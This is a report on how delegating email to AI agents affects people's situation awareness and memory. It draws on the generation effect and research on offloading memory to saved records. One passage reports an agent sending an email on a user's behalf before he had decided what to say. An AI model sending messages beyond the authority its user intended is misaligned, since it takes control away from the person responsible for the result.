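# Loss of situation awareness in people who delegate routine messages to AI agents

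## What does a person stop seeing when an agent answers their messages?

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The term comes from military aviation, and researchers now also use it in air traffic control, power plants, medicine and other work in which people respond to changing conditions. It matters in correspondence too, because anyone who runs a business or plans a wedding by email has to know who has asked for what, what they themselves have promised and which questions are still unanswered. During 2026 several large technology companies released AI assistants that read a person's mail, write replies and, with permission, send them. People who use these assistants may know less about their own affairs than they did when they handled each message themselves, and may then miss mistakes they would once have noticed.

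In this report, an agent is an AI system that handles messages with some freedom to act. The principal is the person the agent works for, who is also responsible for the result. Secretaries have long done similar work, but "agent" here does not include human assistants.

Suppose a property manager looks after a few dozen flats and lets an agent handle routine mail. On Tuesday, a tenant whose rent is due on Thursday asks for more time, and the agent grants another ten days. On Friday, the agent checks the rent ledger, finds no payment and drafts a notice that treats the rent as overdue. The name and sum are right and the date matches the lease, but the notice is wrong because it ignores the extension. This is a context-dependent error, which looks correct on the page and can be recognised only by someone who knows or looks up a fact from outside the message. The manager will stop the notice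 if she remembers the extension or thinks to check for one.

### Four degrees of delegation

How much she could know about the extension depends on how much of the work she has delegated. Delegation has four degrees, which differ in what the principal still has to do.

| Degree | What the principal still reads | What the principal still decides | What the principal still writes |
|---|---|---|---|
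| Triage: the agent selects what the principal sees | The messages the agent passes on, or a summary of them | How to answer those messages | Every reply |
| Drafting: the agent writes text for the principal to edit | The draft, and the incoming message if they open it | What the reply should say and whether it goes out | Changes to the draft |
| Approval: the agent sends after a yes | The finished reply, or a description of it | Yes or no | Nothing |
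| Automatic sending: the agent sends without asking | A log or a later summary, if they look | The standing instructions, in advance | Nothing after the instructions |

Outlook users can triage mail by typing a command that tells Microsoft's Copilot assistant to pin, flag, archive or delete messages, or mark them as read. Copilot asks for confirmation only when a command affects more than five messages. The user still chooses the rule but doesn't have to open the messages it applies to. After a few such commands, the read and unread labels no longer show which messages she has actually read.

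Newer agents select which messages need a person's attention. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) described in late November how three agents (Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet) summarise his inbox every morning. He also had Muse build a standing overview of the messages he needs to answer, the deadlines for answering them, and the status of matters where he is waiting for someone else. At first he still checked the inbox himself, but a few months later he was comfortable no longer doing so. He suggests, half-jokingly, that anyone who hasn't heard back from him should blame the agent.

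Yet Siegler turns down every draft the agents offer, even though he doesn't think the drafts are bad. He wants to know what an agent is telling people in his name and "what I'm signing up for", and he finds reviewing drafts tedious. So he has delegated much of the reading but still does all of the writing himself. Someone else might do the reverse, opening every message and letting an agent write the answers. The degrees of delegation therefore don't form a single scale on which each degree includes the one before, and a person could end up knowing less because they read less, write less, or both.

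A principal will find it hard to notice a message that triage has hidden, because the inbox looks the same as if the message had never been sent. In *Why Can't AI Empty My Inbox?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes trying a filter on one of his inboxes. Nearly all the messages it left interested him, but it sometimes removed mail it should have kept. These mistakes did little harm because Newport could find the missing messages in the tool's daily briefings, and nothing urgent arrives at that address. The risk is greater for a principal who skips the briefings or whose filtered mail includes messages from a tenant with a deadline.

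Triage can also add to what people know. In *How I’m Using AI Agents*, the journalist Jeremy Caplan (2026) says that his agents alerted him to an important contract he had overlooked. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Sanuj Bhatia (2026) describes getting a morning rundown of important mail from an agent named Instinct, and admits that he hadn't been getting to many of those emails before. A fair comparison would set the agent's summary against what the person would have read without it, which may not be much in a busy month.

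When an agent drafts a reply, the principal can still read and change it before it is sent. Google added drafting in May 2026 to AI Inbox, the part of Gmail that ranks messages and tasks by importance. When an email needs a quick reply, AI Inbox writes one so that the user can, in Google's words, "review and respond in seconds" (Yulie Kwon Kim, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*, 2026). A few seconds are enough to see whether a reply is polite and answers the question, but probably not to compare it with last week's correspondence. The user may not have read the whole incoming thread either, because Gmail now summarizes long exchanges when someone opens them (Google, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*).

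A person who only approves an agent's messages answers yes or no instead of editing them. Anthropic's assistant Claude can search a Gmail account, write drafts, and send, answer or forward mail. By default, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, it asks the user each time before it sends, replies or forwards. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* lists the reading tools under "Always allow" and the writing and deleting tools under "Needs approval", so the agent can go through a thread on its own and involve the user only at the last step. A property manager who tapped yes on Tuesday would at least have had the extension on her screen for a moment, but she would not have had to work out how many days to give.

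An agent may be acting with a different degree of autonomy from the one its user believes they chose. Bhatia was using Instinct to draft a reply to a company's press representative when the agent sent the email before he had decided what to say. In effect, it was sending automatically while he was still drafting. No harm came of it, and he has since told the agent always to ask for his permission.

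People can also choose to let an agent send messages automatically. In Auto mode, Claude may send mail without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. When the company announced that Claude could send from Gmail, it told users that they control when Claude needs their approval. Many responded that they worried about mail being sent without their seeing it, according to TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*.

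OpenAI gives ChatGPT users finer choices. The settings in *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* range from "Always ask", through permission to read and permission for low-risk actions, to "Allow all actions", which OpenAI leaves out of the standard account-wide menu but may offer for a single app or account. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review because they can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. These controls all concern the harm an action might do. The agent's risk check might well allow a small favour like a ten-day extension, but the manager will still need to know about it on Friday.

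Agents can now also start work without a new request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company introduced dots on 29 September 2026. These are always-on agents that pursue a goal between conversations, and the user defines what they may do alone. The same day, OpenAI let users set up automations that begin when something changes in a connected app. Anthropic opened Claude Duet, a comparable agent, to some paying subscribers as a research preview on 21 October, according to its *Release notes* (2026). The first-hand accounts are therefore early, and they come from people who write about technology and enjoy testing it. They show what the products allow and what a few attentive users have done with them, but none of the writers tested what he still knew about his own mail.

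### What there is to know about one's own mail

Mica Endsley, the human factors researcher who first formally defined situation awareness in 1988, divides it into three levels. At the first level, a person perceives the elements of a situation, such as altitude, fuel and another aircraft for a pilot. At the second, the person understands what those elements mean for their goals, and at the third, they predict the state of those elements in the near future. Each level depends on the one before, since nobody can work out what a fact implies without knowing it, but a person can reach one level without reaching the next.

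In correspondence, perceiving means knowing what arrived and what went out. In Tuesday's exchange, the property manager would need to know that the tenant wrote and that the agent answered. Understanding means knowing what the exchange commits her to. A commitment is anything a message binds the principal to, such as a date, a price, a favour or a refusal, and here it is a new date for the rent. Projecting means foreseeing that the money will arrive late, that the ledger will show a gap on Friday, and that any routine that works from the ledger will classify this tenant as a defaulter.

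A line in a daily summary such as "answered the tenant in flat 12 about rent" would give her the first level and very little of the second. "Gave flat 12 ten more days" would give her both. Neither line mentions the ledger. An experienced manager might still think of it at once, because she knows how rents, ledgers and notices fit together and needs only a small cue, while someone new to the job would probably need more detail.

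Some ways of delegating hand over the second level along with the first. In September 2026 Eric Hal Schwartz described such an arrangement in TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*. ChatGPT watched his inbox and could interrupt him only when a message created an obligation, in which case it was to suggest a response and have a draft ready. This rule is sensible for a person who checks email compulsively, but it lets the agent decide what counts as an obligation. If the agent mistakes a request for small talk, the person who could have recognised the request never sees it.

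Endsley also separates situation awareness, which is a state of knowledge, from the process by which people reach it. Reading forty messages before breakfast is a process, while knowing about the extension is a state. If a good summary produces the same state in two minutes, the principal loses only the chore of reading. Too much information, such as an overfull inbox, is itself a recognised cause of poor awareness. But doing the work may help people remember what they learn. A manager who worked out the ten days and typed them herself might remember them better than one who read them in a list. Neither the products' own pages nor the recollections of satisfied users can settle whether this is so.

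### From less reading to missed errors

The worry about the property manager rests on three claims: that delegation leads her to read and write less, that she therefore knows less about what has happened and what she has promised, and that, as a result, she catches fewer of the agent's errors. Each claim could be true even if the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

A person whose agent composes her replies writes less, almost by definition. She probably reads less too. Siegler, for example, stopped double-checking his inbox. But Caplan's agents showed him a contract he would otherwise have missed, and a manager who saves an hour on routine mail could use it to read the difficult letters properly.

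Whether reading and writing fewer messages leaves her knowing less depends on her memory and on the records available to her. She knows no less if a summary informs her as well as the thread would have, or if she would have forgotten the extension by Friday even after typing the reply herself, which is quite possible for someone with a few dozen tenants.

Knowing less does not necessarily mean catching fewer errors. Some errors, such as a misspelt name or a rent with an extra zero, can be spotted without background knowledge. A manager who has forgotten what happened on Tuesday could also search the sent mail before she approves a notice, if something prompts her to. People who watch automation instead of doing the task are worse at detecting failures, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. But much of the research on it comes from settings such as aviation and power operations, where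 the work is continuous and the instruments are in view.

Critics of situation awareness also complain that the concept is used in circular arguments. Investigators say that an operator erred because he had lost awareness, then cite the error as evidence that he had lost it. This reasoning would make the chain true whatever happened in the manager's office. To avoid it, somebody has to find out what the manager knows before the notice appears, for instance by asking her on Friday morning what date flat 12 has to pay by, and then check separately whether she stops the notice. She might give the right date and still approve the notice because she didn't read it.

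## Does writing a reply make its content easier to remember?

People usually remember material they produced a little better than material they only read. Psychologists have studied this advantage, called the generation effect, since the 1970s. Most of the evidence comes from lists of single words, which are very different from a letter to a tenant, though some research on conversation is more comparable.

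### Producing a word and reading it

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) tested whether people remember a word better when they come up with it themselves. People who choose freely may pick words they would have remembered anyway, so both groups needed to end up with the same words. One group of students got a rule, a cue word and the first letter of the answer. Under the rule "synonym", a card reading "rapid–f" leads nearly everyone to "fast". Students in the read condition got a card with the full pair, "rapid–fast". Both groups said both words aloud, so neither had more practice at speaking them.

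After 100 such cards, the students had to pick the answers out of sets of three words. Those who had produced the answers recognised more of them and felt surer of their choices. The same advantage appeared in four further experiments, each with 12 or 24 students. It held when the same student produced some words and read others, when students had not been warned of a test, and when they had to recall the words instead of recognising them. The gap was modest in the last experiment, where students given a cue word recalled 68% of the partners they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

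Cue words benefited less, if at all. Students who produced "cave" in response to "save" were no better at recognising "save" afterwards. In the recall experiment, the figures for cue words were 53% and 51%, but there were too few students for Slamecka and Graf to be sure that cues benefited less than answers. If correspondence works the same way, writing a reply helps the manager remember what she said but not what the tenant asked. This matters when a reply is short. If a tenant asks "could I pay ten days late?" and the manager writes "sure, no problem", she has only read the words that define the commitment.

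Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) combined 445 results from 86 studies in a review also titled *The generation effect*. They found that producing material rather than reading it improved memory by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen producer would outscore a randomly chosen reader about 61 times in 100, where 50 would mean no advantage.

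McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, combined 310 experiments and found that people remembered on average 48% of what they had read and 58% of what they had produced. Larger studies tended to find smaller gains, which may mean that some disappointing results went unpublished. The estimated gain for an infinitely large study is eight percentage points. If the averages held for mail, a manager would remember about five of every ten promises she read and about six of every ten she wrote.

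Several conditions that are normal in correspondence make the gain larger. It was about 16 points when people worked at their own pace and 9 when the experimenter timed them. It was also larger when people did not expect a test, apparently because those who expect one read more carefully, and few people read email to memorise it. The gain was about 16 points after more than a day, against 10 on an immediate test, so it may grow over time. But these figures come from different studies, and other differences between the studies could explain some of the increase. Other conditions that managers face make the gain smaller. It fell from 12 points with 25 or fewer items to 6 with more than 50, and it was smaller for writing or typing than for speaking.

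### Why producing a word might help

The one test so far counts against the most obvious explanation, that coming up with a word takes more mental effort than reading one and the effort leaves a stronger memory. If that were so, harder tasks should help more. McCurdy and colleagues looked at the studies that had varied difficulty and found practically the same gain for easy tasks (17.7 points) as for hard ones (17.1). This doesn't rule out effort completely, because they had to accept each study's own definition of what was hard.

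Another account is that generating an answer strengthens its link to the cue. A person who has to produce "fast" from "rapid" must connect the two words, while someone who reads both can ignore the connection. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) concluded that generating strengthens both this link and memory of the answer itself, because no single mechanism could explain how the effect changed between tests with cues and tests without them. McCurdy and colleagues found gains of 14 points for recognising words, 13 for recalling them from a cue and just under 10 for recalling them with no cue. They count this as support for the two-part account, but the support is fairly weak, since any theory in which generating helps memory would also predict a gain on every kind of test. The smaller gain without cues does fit the account, because the usual task links each answer to its cue and gives people no reason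 to link one answer to the next.

The remaining account is that producing a word makes people process its meaning more richly. Producing items improved memory by 13 points for real words and 21 for numbers, but not at all for made-up words such as "dand". Gardiner and Hampton (1985) showed that meaning alone is not enough, since generating helped with familiar compounds such as "cheesecake" but not with "cheese ketchup", although anybody can understand both words. They concluded that the item has to form a coherent unit for the person. The result for numbers is encouraging for someone who handles rents and dates, but it comes mostly from people working out the answers to sums. It therefore applies better to a manager who counts ten days forward on a calendar than to one who copies a date.

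None of these experiments used email, so applying them to an agent's drafts is an inference. All the accounts predict that the manager will remember most after writing a reply and least after pressing approve, but their predictions about editing differ. If memory depends on effort, she should remember a clumsy draft that takes five minutes to repair for longer than a good one, even if she only fixes the grammar. If it depends on forming links, editing helps only when she connects the tenant's request with the answer, and she can polish a draft's tone without opening the request. If it depends on thinking about meaning, changing "ten days" to "seven" should help her remember the number, but moving a comma should not.

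The same reasoning applies to approving a draft. A screen that shows the request beside the reply lets her connect the two, but she can approve the reply without doing so. If she stops to ask whether ten days is too generous, she may process the meaning nearly as well as if she had written the sentence. The effort account has the least support, so the time a person spends tidying drafts is probably a poor guide to what they will remember of them.

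How freely people can choose their words also seems to affect how well they remember them. Most laboratory tasks have one acceptable answer, and McCurdy and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many hints they gave. People who had only a cue word to go on later recalled 72% of their answers from the cue, compared with 57% for people who also had a rule and some of the letters. On recognition tests, the amount of freedom made no clear difference. These percentages measure different groups' memory for their own answers, not their advantage over readers. They therefore only suggest that people remember more from composing on a blank page than from completing something largely finished, such as an agent's draft.

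### Where the advantage shrinks or reverses

In many of these experiments each person produces half of the words and reads the other half. People who notice the difference may rehearse the words they produced and neglect the rest. Hirshman and Bjork warned that this makes the effect look bigger than it is, because some of the gain for the produced words comes from neglecting the read words. McCurdy and colleagues found a gap of 14 points between produced and read words when the same people did both tasks, and 7 points when separate groups did them.

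If the manager writes the difficult letters and leaves the routine ones to an agent, her situation resembles the comparison in which each person does both tasks. She may remember her own letters well partly because she pays less attention to the others. That could be a sensible use of limited memory, unless the routine letters contain extensions. The comparison between separate groups is a better guide to what she would lose by handing over all her writing, and it shows a gap half the size of the one found when each person does both.

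The advantage of producing words over reading them can disappear or reverse when people have to recall a whole list without cues. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010), quoted in Matuschak's notes *Generation effect*, explain that people who produce every word on a list concentrate on each word separately and lose track of the order. Order helps people recall a list, so losing track of it can cancel the benefit to individual words, and sometimes readers recall more. This disadvantage may not last. In an experiment by Mulligan and Peterson (2015), described by McCurdy and colleagues, readers recalled more at first, but people who had produced the words forgot less over two days and then recalled slightly more.

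Order matters more in correspondence than in a word list. The meaning of a promise to pay by the 20th depends on whether it came before or after a refusal. But email programs date every message and keep replies in sequence, and the manager will rarely need to list everything she wrote that week. On Friday she has a notice with a tenant's name on it, so her task is more like recall from a cue, where generating the material has helped fairly consistently.

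Generating material helps people remember its context less than it helps them remember the material itself. Averaged over all kinds of context, McCurdy and colleagues found an advantage of only three points for people who had generated the material. Those people were better at remembering details such as where they had met a word, but worse at remembering its colour or typeface, which matter little to a property manager. Source memory, or remembering where something came from, matters more to her. In one of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, students also had to say whether they had produced or read each word they recognised, and they were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That experiment took a single session, and a principal who has mixed her own replies with an agent's for months may find it harder to say which of them made a promise.

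### Memory for conversation

Conversation is more like correspondence than a word list is, because people speak for a reason and their replies depend on what came before. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, brought students into a laboratory in groups of three. Two of them talked for five minutes while the third sat within earshot playing chess against a computer, and they rotated until each pair had talked. The students then watched a 20-minute film about astrophysics, after which the researchers unexpectedly asked them to write down everything they could remember from all three conversations.

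The researchers divided the transcripts into small units of meaning and counted a unit as recalled if the student gave the gist of it. Speakers recalled 30% of what they had said, the people they were talking to recalled 23% of it, and overhearers recalled 12%. These percentages are low, but the units included unimportant remarks like "oh damn". Excluding comments and inferences, 95% of what the students wrote down matched something in the conversation.

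People mostly forgot things and seldom invented them, and different people forgot different things. Both partners recalled the same unit in only 12% of cases. A tenant may clearly remember an extension that the manager has forgotten, even when no agent is involved.

When an agent handles the exchange, the manager is in some ways like the overhearer, because she took no part and the two sides may have left out things they both knew. The odds of recalling a given unit were about five times as high for active partners as for overhearers. But the overhearers were also busy with a chess game, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being left out from that of distraction. A manager can also read a thread slowly or twice, while an overhearer hears each remark only once.

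Not every study finds that people remember what they said in a conversation better than what their partner said. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues review the earlier work, in which Ross and Sicoly found that people recalled 5.6% of their own contributions and 2.6% of their partner's after three or four days. A previous study by Brown-Schmidt and other colleagues found 16.7% and 12.7% after a week. But Benoit and Benoit found 15% for people's own statements and 17% for their partner's after seven minutes, and Stafford and Daly found no advantage either.

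Miller and colleagues suggested that the topic of conversation could explain the conflicting results. Two strangers getting acquainted may remember their own small talk but think it too trivial to write down. If so, the studies that showed no advantage partly measured what people thought worth reporting, and the advantage should be clearer for subjects that matter to the speaker, such as commitments. The studies' percentages can't be compared closely because the conversations and delays differed so much.

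### Remembering whom one told

A manager with a few dozen tenants could remember granting a tenant ten days but forget which tenant. Gopie and MacLeod (2009) studied this kind of error in *Destination Memory*. Thirty students told 50 facts to photographs of 50 famous people, one fact to each, and another thirty read facts that the famous people were supposedly telling them. All sixty then judged whether particular facts and faces belonged together. The tellers scored 0.44 and the receivers 0.60 (correct answers minus false alarms). The two groups recognised the facts themselves about equally well.

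The researchers attribute the difference to attention, because speakers concentrate on themselves and on getting the words out, which leaves less attention for the listener. In a second experiment, students who told the photographs personal facts, such as their own zodiac sign, scored 0.21, while students who told ordinary facts scored 0.45. In a third, saying the famous person's name before the fact raised the score from about 0.36 to 0.50.

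The students who told personal facts also had to come up with them, so generating the facts might itself have made them worse at remembering whom they had told. Pinto and Albuquerque (2023), in *The influence of information generation on destination memory*, tested the effects of generating information and telling personal facts separately. Their participants were also worse at remembering whom they had told when they told celebrities' photographs personal facts rather than familiar proverbs. But supplying the last word of a proverb ("Out of sight, out of…") did not make them any worse at this than reading out the whole proverb. The impairment therefore seems to come from attention to oneself. However, supplying one word is a very light form of generating, and Pinto and Albuquerque also describe earlier experiments in which people who answered questions remembered the content better but were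 worse at remembering which of three faces had asked.

In *Source and destination memory* (Lindner, Drouin and colleagues, 2015), people read sentences aloud to two real examiners and listened to sentences from them. In all three experiments, people remembered the sentences they had read aloud better than those they had heard. Only the experiment that made telling more demanding showed clearly worse memory for whom people had told than for who had told them. The advantage for content therefore looks more reliable than the difficulty with recipients.

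Email may also prevent some of this confusion, because typing a tenant's name in a greeting resembles the step that helped Gopie and MacLeod's students. The manager also knows her tenants, while the students were addressing photographs of strangers. *Destination memory* (El Haj, 2023) lists familiarity among the recipient's features that can affect this kind of memory. If an agent fills in the address and greeting, the manager no longer types the name, but she still knows the tenant.

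### From word lists to promises

The effect also appears with longer material, which is one reason to expect some benefit outside the laboratory. Schindler and Richter (2023) combined experiments on learning from texts and found that people who generated the content themselves did 0.41 standard deviations better than people who read it, almost exactly the average for word lists. Extra study time did not account for the gain. However, those people were trying to learn what a text said, while the manager is trying to get through her mail.

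The experiments mostly used lists of distinct words and tested people within the hour. Writing may help less with real replies. A promise to a tenant has consequences, and people may remember an important promise whether they wrote it or read it. But routine replies resemble one another, and a manager who has typed "that's fine, just let me know when you've paid" thirty times since January may not be able to tell one occasion from another.

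On the other hand, someone who writes a reply usually has to decide something, which participants in the word-list experiments did not. Gopie and MacLeod cite Marsh and Hicks (2002), whose participants gave virtual objects to two fictitious people and received objects from them. They remembered giving better than receiving only when they chose the recipient. If the benefit comes from deciding, a manager who tells her agent "give flat 12 ten more days" and never sees the letter might remember the extension about as well as if she had written it. Typing out her business partner's decision might help her memory less than the word-list experiments suggest. None of the studies described so far separates deciding from composing in a real exchange, but experiments on text that people write with AI come closer.

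Writing her own replies would therefore probably improve her memory only slightly. She might remember one more commitment in every ten, mostly from letters where she had to work something out. That is too little to make her memory a reliable check on an agent. This estimate also compares writing with careful reading. Slamecka and Graf's readers looked at every word and said it aloud, which is more than many people do before approving a draft.

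## Does relying on a saved record weaken memory and the power to notice changes?

A manager who has forgotten what she promised the residents of flat 12 can look it up. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert (2016) define as relying on an outside act or aid in place of a mental one. The record she relies on, called an external store, may be her sent-mail folder, which holds the messages themselves, or an agent's log, which may only describe them. Looking something up is usually far more accurate than remembering it, but people who expect to have a record remember less of what they put in it and often fail to notice when somebody has changed it.

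### Losing a list one expected to keep

In the standard experiment, people write down a list of words, lose access to it for a few seconds and then get it back for a memory test. After three rounds they have good reason to expect it back, but in the fourth round nobody gets it. Half of the participants know this before they start writing, and the other half find out only when the test begins. Everyone writes down the same kind of list, so any difference in recall comes from what people expected to happen to it.

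Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, ran this experiment online with 90 people and repeated it with 110. Participants typed lists of 20 words at their own pace. They reproduced about 97% of the words when they had the list in front of them. Without it, people who had expected to keep it recalled 24%, while people who knew they would lose it recalled 47%. In the repeat, the figures were 26% and 43%.

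Eskritt and Ma (2014) found a similar loss with pictures. People who noted where each picture was and then lost access to their notes remembered the positions less well than people who could not take notes.

A loss of around 20 percentage points is about twice the average gain from producing words instead of reading them, but not all of it should be attributed to using an agent. The people who knew they would lose the list were trying to memorise it. The manager doesn't memorise her replies, and she probably didn't before she had an agent either, because her sent-mail folder kept them. She was already in the position of the people who expected to keep their list. An agent can add to the loss only if she still makes some effort to remember. For example, she may keep the week's deadlines in her head because searching for them is tedious, and stop doing so once she can ask the agent.

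### Less effort, and what it leaves behind

The obvious explanation is that people who count on having a list don't try to learn it. Kelly and Risko tested this by timing how long participants spent on each word and asking them afterwards whether they had used any technique to remember the words, such as making up a story. People who knew they would lose the list spent 0.76 seconds longer on each word than in the previous round (0.53 seconds in the repeat), while those who expected to keep it hardly changed their pace. Of those who knew they would lose it, 82% described a technique, compared with 40% of those who expected to keep it. In the repeat, the figures were 55% and 27%.

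Effort explains only part of the loss. The change in study time accounted for 21% of the gap in recall in the original experiment and 27% in the repeat. In separate analyses, the use of a technique accounted for 45% and 37%. These measures are crude because people reported their techniques after the test, when a poor result may have influenced their answers. Kelly and Risko also suggest that the surprise of finding the list gone may itself disrupt recall. If so, part of the loss occurs only when a record unexpectedly fails, and a manager whose search works would not experience that part.

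The pattern of which words people forget is better evidence for the effort account. People usually recall the opening words of a list especially well, because they have had the most chance to rehearse them. If people who expect to keep a list rehearse less, they should lose much of that advantage. In an earlier experiment by the same pair, with 64 students, those who expected to keep their list recalled 42% of the first two words, while those who knew they would lose it recalled 77%. For the last two words, which are still fresh and need little rehearsal, those who expected to keep the list did better (61% against 48%), but the difference was small enough to be chance. The pattern was weaker in a later experiment, where expecting to keep the list lowered recall by 34 percentage points for words at the start and 22 for words in the middle. The extra harm to opening words is therefore probably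 smaller than it first seemed.

By the same reasoning, people should still remember what they take in without trying, such as the general theme of a list. *The gist of it* (Lu, Kelly and Risko, 2021) tested this in six experiments. Some participants studied lists with a common theme, such as "nurse", "patient" and "medicine", while others studied the same words shuffled so that no list had a theme. In the last experiment, 164 people were tested after about three and a half minutes. Expecting to have the list cut their recall of shuffled words from 52% to 23%, and of themed words from 63% to 41%, so the theme helped at least as much when people had counted on having the list. Lu and colleagues explain that people grasp a theme quickly and easily and can then use it to recall the words, whereas remembering the exact words takes more effort.

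A list's theme can also lead people to remember words that were not on it. The researchers had left the most obvious word, such as "doctor", off each themed list. In the last experiment, people falsely recalled this word 44% of the time when they had expected to keep the list and 20% when they had not. Two of the other experiments showed a similar rise. The remaining three, in which people wrote a list they expected to keep and a list they expected to lose side by side, showed no clear change.

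If the pattern carries over to mail, the manager will remember that several tenants are behind with the rent and that she has been lenient. She is more likely to forget that she gave flat 12 ten days to pay, and might remember giving them a week because she usually gives a week. She would probably remember an unusual request, such as a tenant asking to keep a snake, because expecting to keep a list does little harm to memory for items that stand out. When one word on a list appeared in large red type, people remembered it well whether or not they expected to keep the list.

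People seem to have a fair idea of how much they have lost. Before each test in their last experiment, Lu and colleagues asked participants how many words they would recall. Those who had just learned that they would not get the list they expected lowered their estimates. They were still slightly overconfident, but the overconfidence disappeared when the researchers excluded 17 people whose guesses were far off, some of whom may have misunderstood the instructions. This is encouraging because people who know they have forgotten details have a reason to check them.

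### The "Google effect" and its replications

In one experiment from the best-known work on this subject (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), people typed facts into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the facts, and half believed it would erase them. Nobody could consult the facts during the test. People who believed the computer had erased the facts recalled more of them.

Camerer and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate a different experiment from the same article. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a public record of replication attempts, lists only this attempt and gives its outcome as "failed", and the work has a reputation for having failed to replicate. In the experiment they repeated, people tried to answer hard general-knowledge questions and then named the colours in which various words appeared. Sparrow and her colleagues had found that hard questions made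 people slower to name the colours of words about computers, as if they were already thinking of looking up the answers. Camerer and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to tell from chance. If hard questions had no effect, a difference at least that large would still turn up about 45% of the time.

A further replication of the colour-naming experiment, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, did not confirm the original result. It explains that the first replication was hard to interpret because the original researchers had not supplied their materials and Sparrow later pointed out differences in design that might have affected the result. The experiment tests whether hard questions make people think of computers, not whether people forget what they have saved.

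Schooler and Storm (2021) repeated the comparison between saved and deleted information and found the effect only among people who had first been through a practice phase that showed them the saving worked. This fits the word-list experiments, in which everyone gets three rounds with a list that is always available. The manager has years of evidence that her sent-mail folder keeps what she sends. She has much less experience with her agent's log, so she may at first remember things despite having it, then remember less as she learns to trust it.

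### What saving frees up

Trusting a saved record can also help people remember new material. Storm and Stone (2015) had students study one computer file, File A, and then another, File B. Students remembered more of File B if they had saved File A before studying File B. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, a second study with 48 students confirmed the result, and the benefit disappeared when students thought the saved file might not be there later. It also disappeared when File A held too little to interfere with File B. Storm and Stone conclude that saving lets people set the old material aside, so it interferes less with the new.

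Some of the forgetting is therefore useful. A manager who relies on the record for Tuesday's routine replies may take in Wednesday's letter from her solicitor more thoroughly. Lu and colleagues describe work by Runge and colleagues (2019), which found that offloading can also improve performance on a later task unrelated to the stored material. Both the loss and the benefit seem to depend on trust, so a manager who doubts her agent's log and tries to remember everything herself may recall more of Tuesday's replies but take in less of Wednesday's letter.

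### A word that nobody had dictated

Trusting a saved record becomes a problem when the record is wrong. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019), Risko, Kelly and colleagues tested whether people would notice that their files had been secretly altered. In the first experiment, 72 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada worked through four lists of about 20 words. They heard a word every four seconds and typed it into a text file. The researcher then switched off the screen showing the file, and the student counted backwards in sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, the student wrote on paper the words they had heard and could consult the file while doing so. Beside each word, they rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that it had been on the original list.

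During the counting on the fourth list, the researcher typed an extra word into the file, at the top of the list for half of the students and in the middle for the other half. None of the words, including the extra one, were related to one another.

All 72 students copied out the word they had not heard. Their average confidence that they had heard it was 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it came first, compared with 89% for the words they had heard. Some of the difference between the two positions arose because the students were less sure of first words in general, with only 70% confidence even in a first word they had heard.

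Nineteen students copied the word without believing in it, giving it a confidence of zero. Of these, 17 were in the group that had it at the top. They may have thought they were supposed to report whatever was in the file, and there was no penalty for doing so. Similarly, a manager might act on a log entry she doesn't remember at all because she assumes the log must be right.

The researchers then asked the students a series of increasingly direct questions. When asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 36% of students with the extra word at the top gave answers showing they were fully aware of the change, as did 8% of those with the word in the middle. Finally, the researchers said they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. This time, 53% of the first group and 28% of the second chose correctly, compared with about 5% expected from guessing. Some students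 could evidently identify the added word once they knew there might be one, but had not thought to question the list before.

The second experiment tested whether people would come to remember the extra word themselves. Forty people did the same task, always with the word in the middle. This time their average confidence in it was only 50%, though these figures are rough because each person sees just one altered list. After another half-minute of counting, the researchers took the file away and asked which of a series of words had been on the final list. People said yes to the extra word 60% of the time, to the genuine words 66% of the time, and to entirely new words only 2.5% of the time.

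Risko and colleagues reasonably call this a false memory, but it is an understandable one. By the time of the test, these people had seen the extra word in their own file and copied it out by hand, so it ought to have felt familiar. They misremembered where they had seen it, which is an error of source memory. They made the same kind of error with words from the previous list, placing 40% of them on the final list.

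In the third experiment, 120 participants decided on each word separately instead of copying, in case people had been transcribing their files out of habit. With the file in view, 78% accepted the extra word when it was in the middle and 77% when it came first, so position no longer mattered. They accepted 98% of the genuine words. Later, without the file, they accepted the extra word a little under half the time and genuine words 70% of the time.

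Even people who accepted the extra word showed signs of doubt. When it was in the middle of the list, they took about 1.6 seconds to say yes to it, compared with 1.1 seconds for a genuine word in the same place. So people did not trust the file blindly, but for most the doubt was too slight to change their answer.

### Making people trust the file less

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, looked for ways to make people more alert. In their first experiment, 32 students went through the usual four lists, and the researchers added a word to the last one. The researchers then revealed the added word and asked the students whether they had noticed the change. Only 19% said yes. When the researchers added a word to a fifth list, the share who accepted it fell from 94% to 72%.

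In a larger online experiment, researchers asked 160 people to type only the words they believed had been on the list. The share who reproduced the added word fell from 78% on the fourth list to 41% on the fifth among those who learned about the first alteration, and from 65% to 58% among those who didn't. Those who learned about it still reproduced about nine in ten of the genuine words used for comparison, so the news did not make them suspicious of everything.

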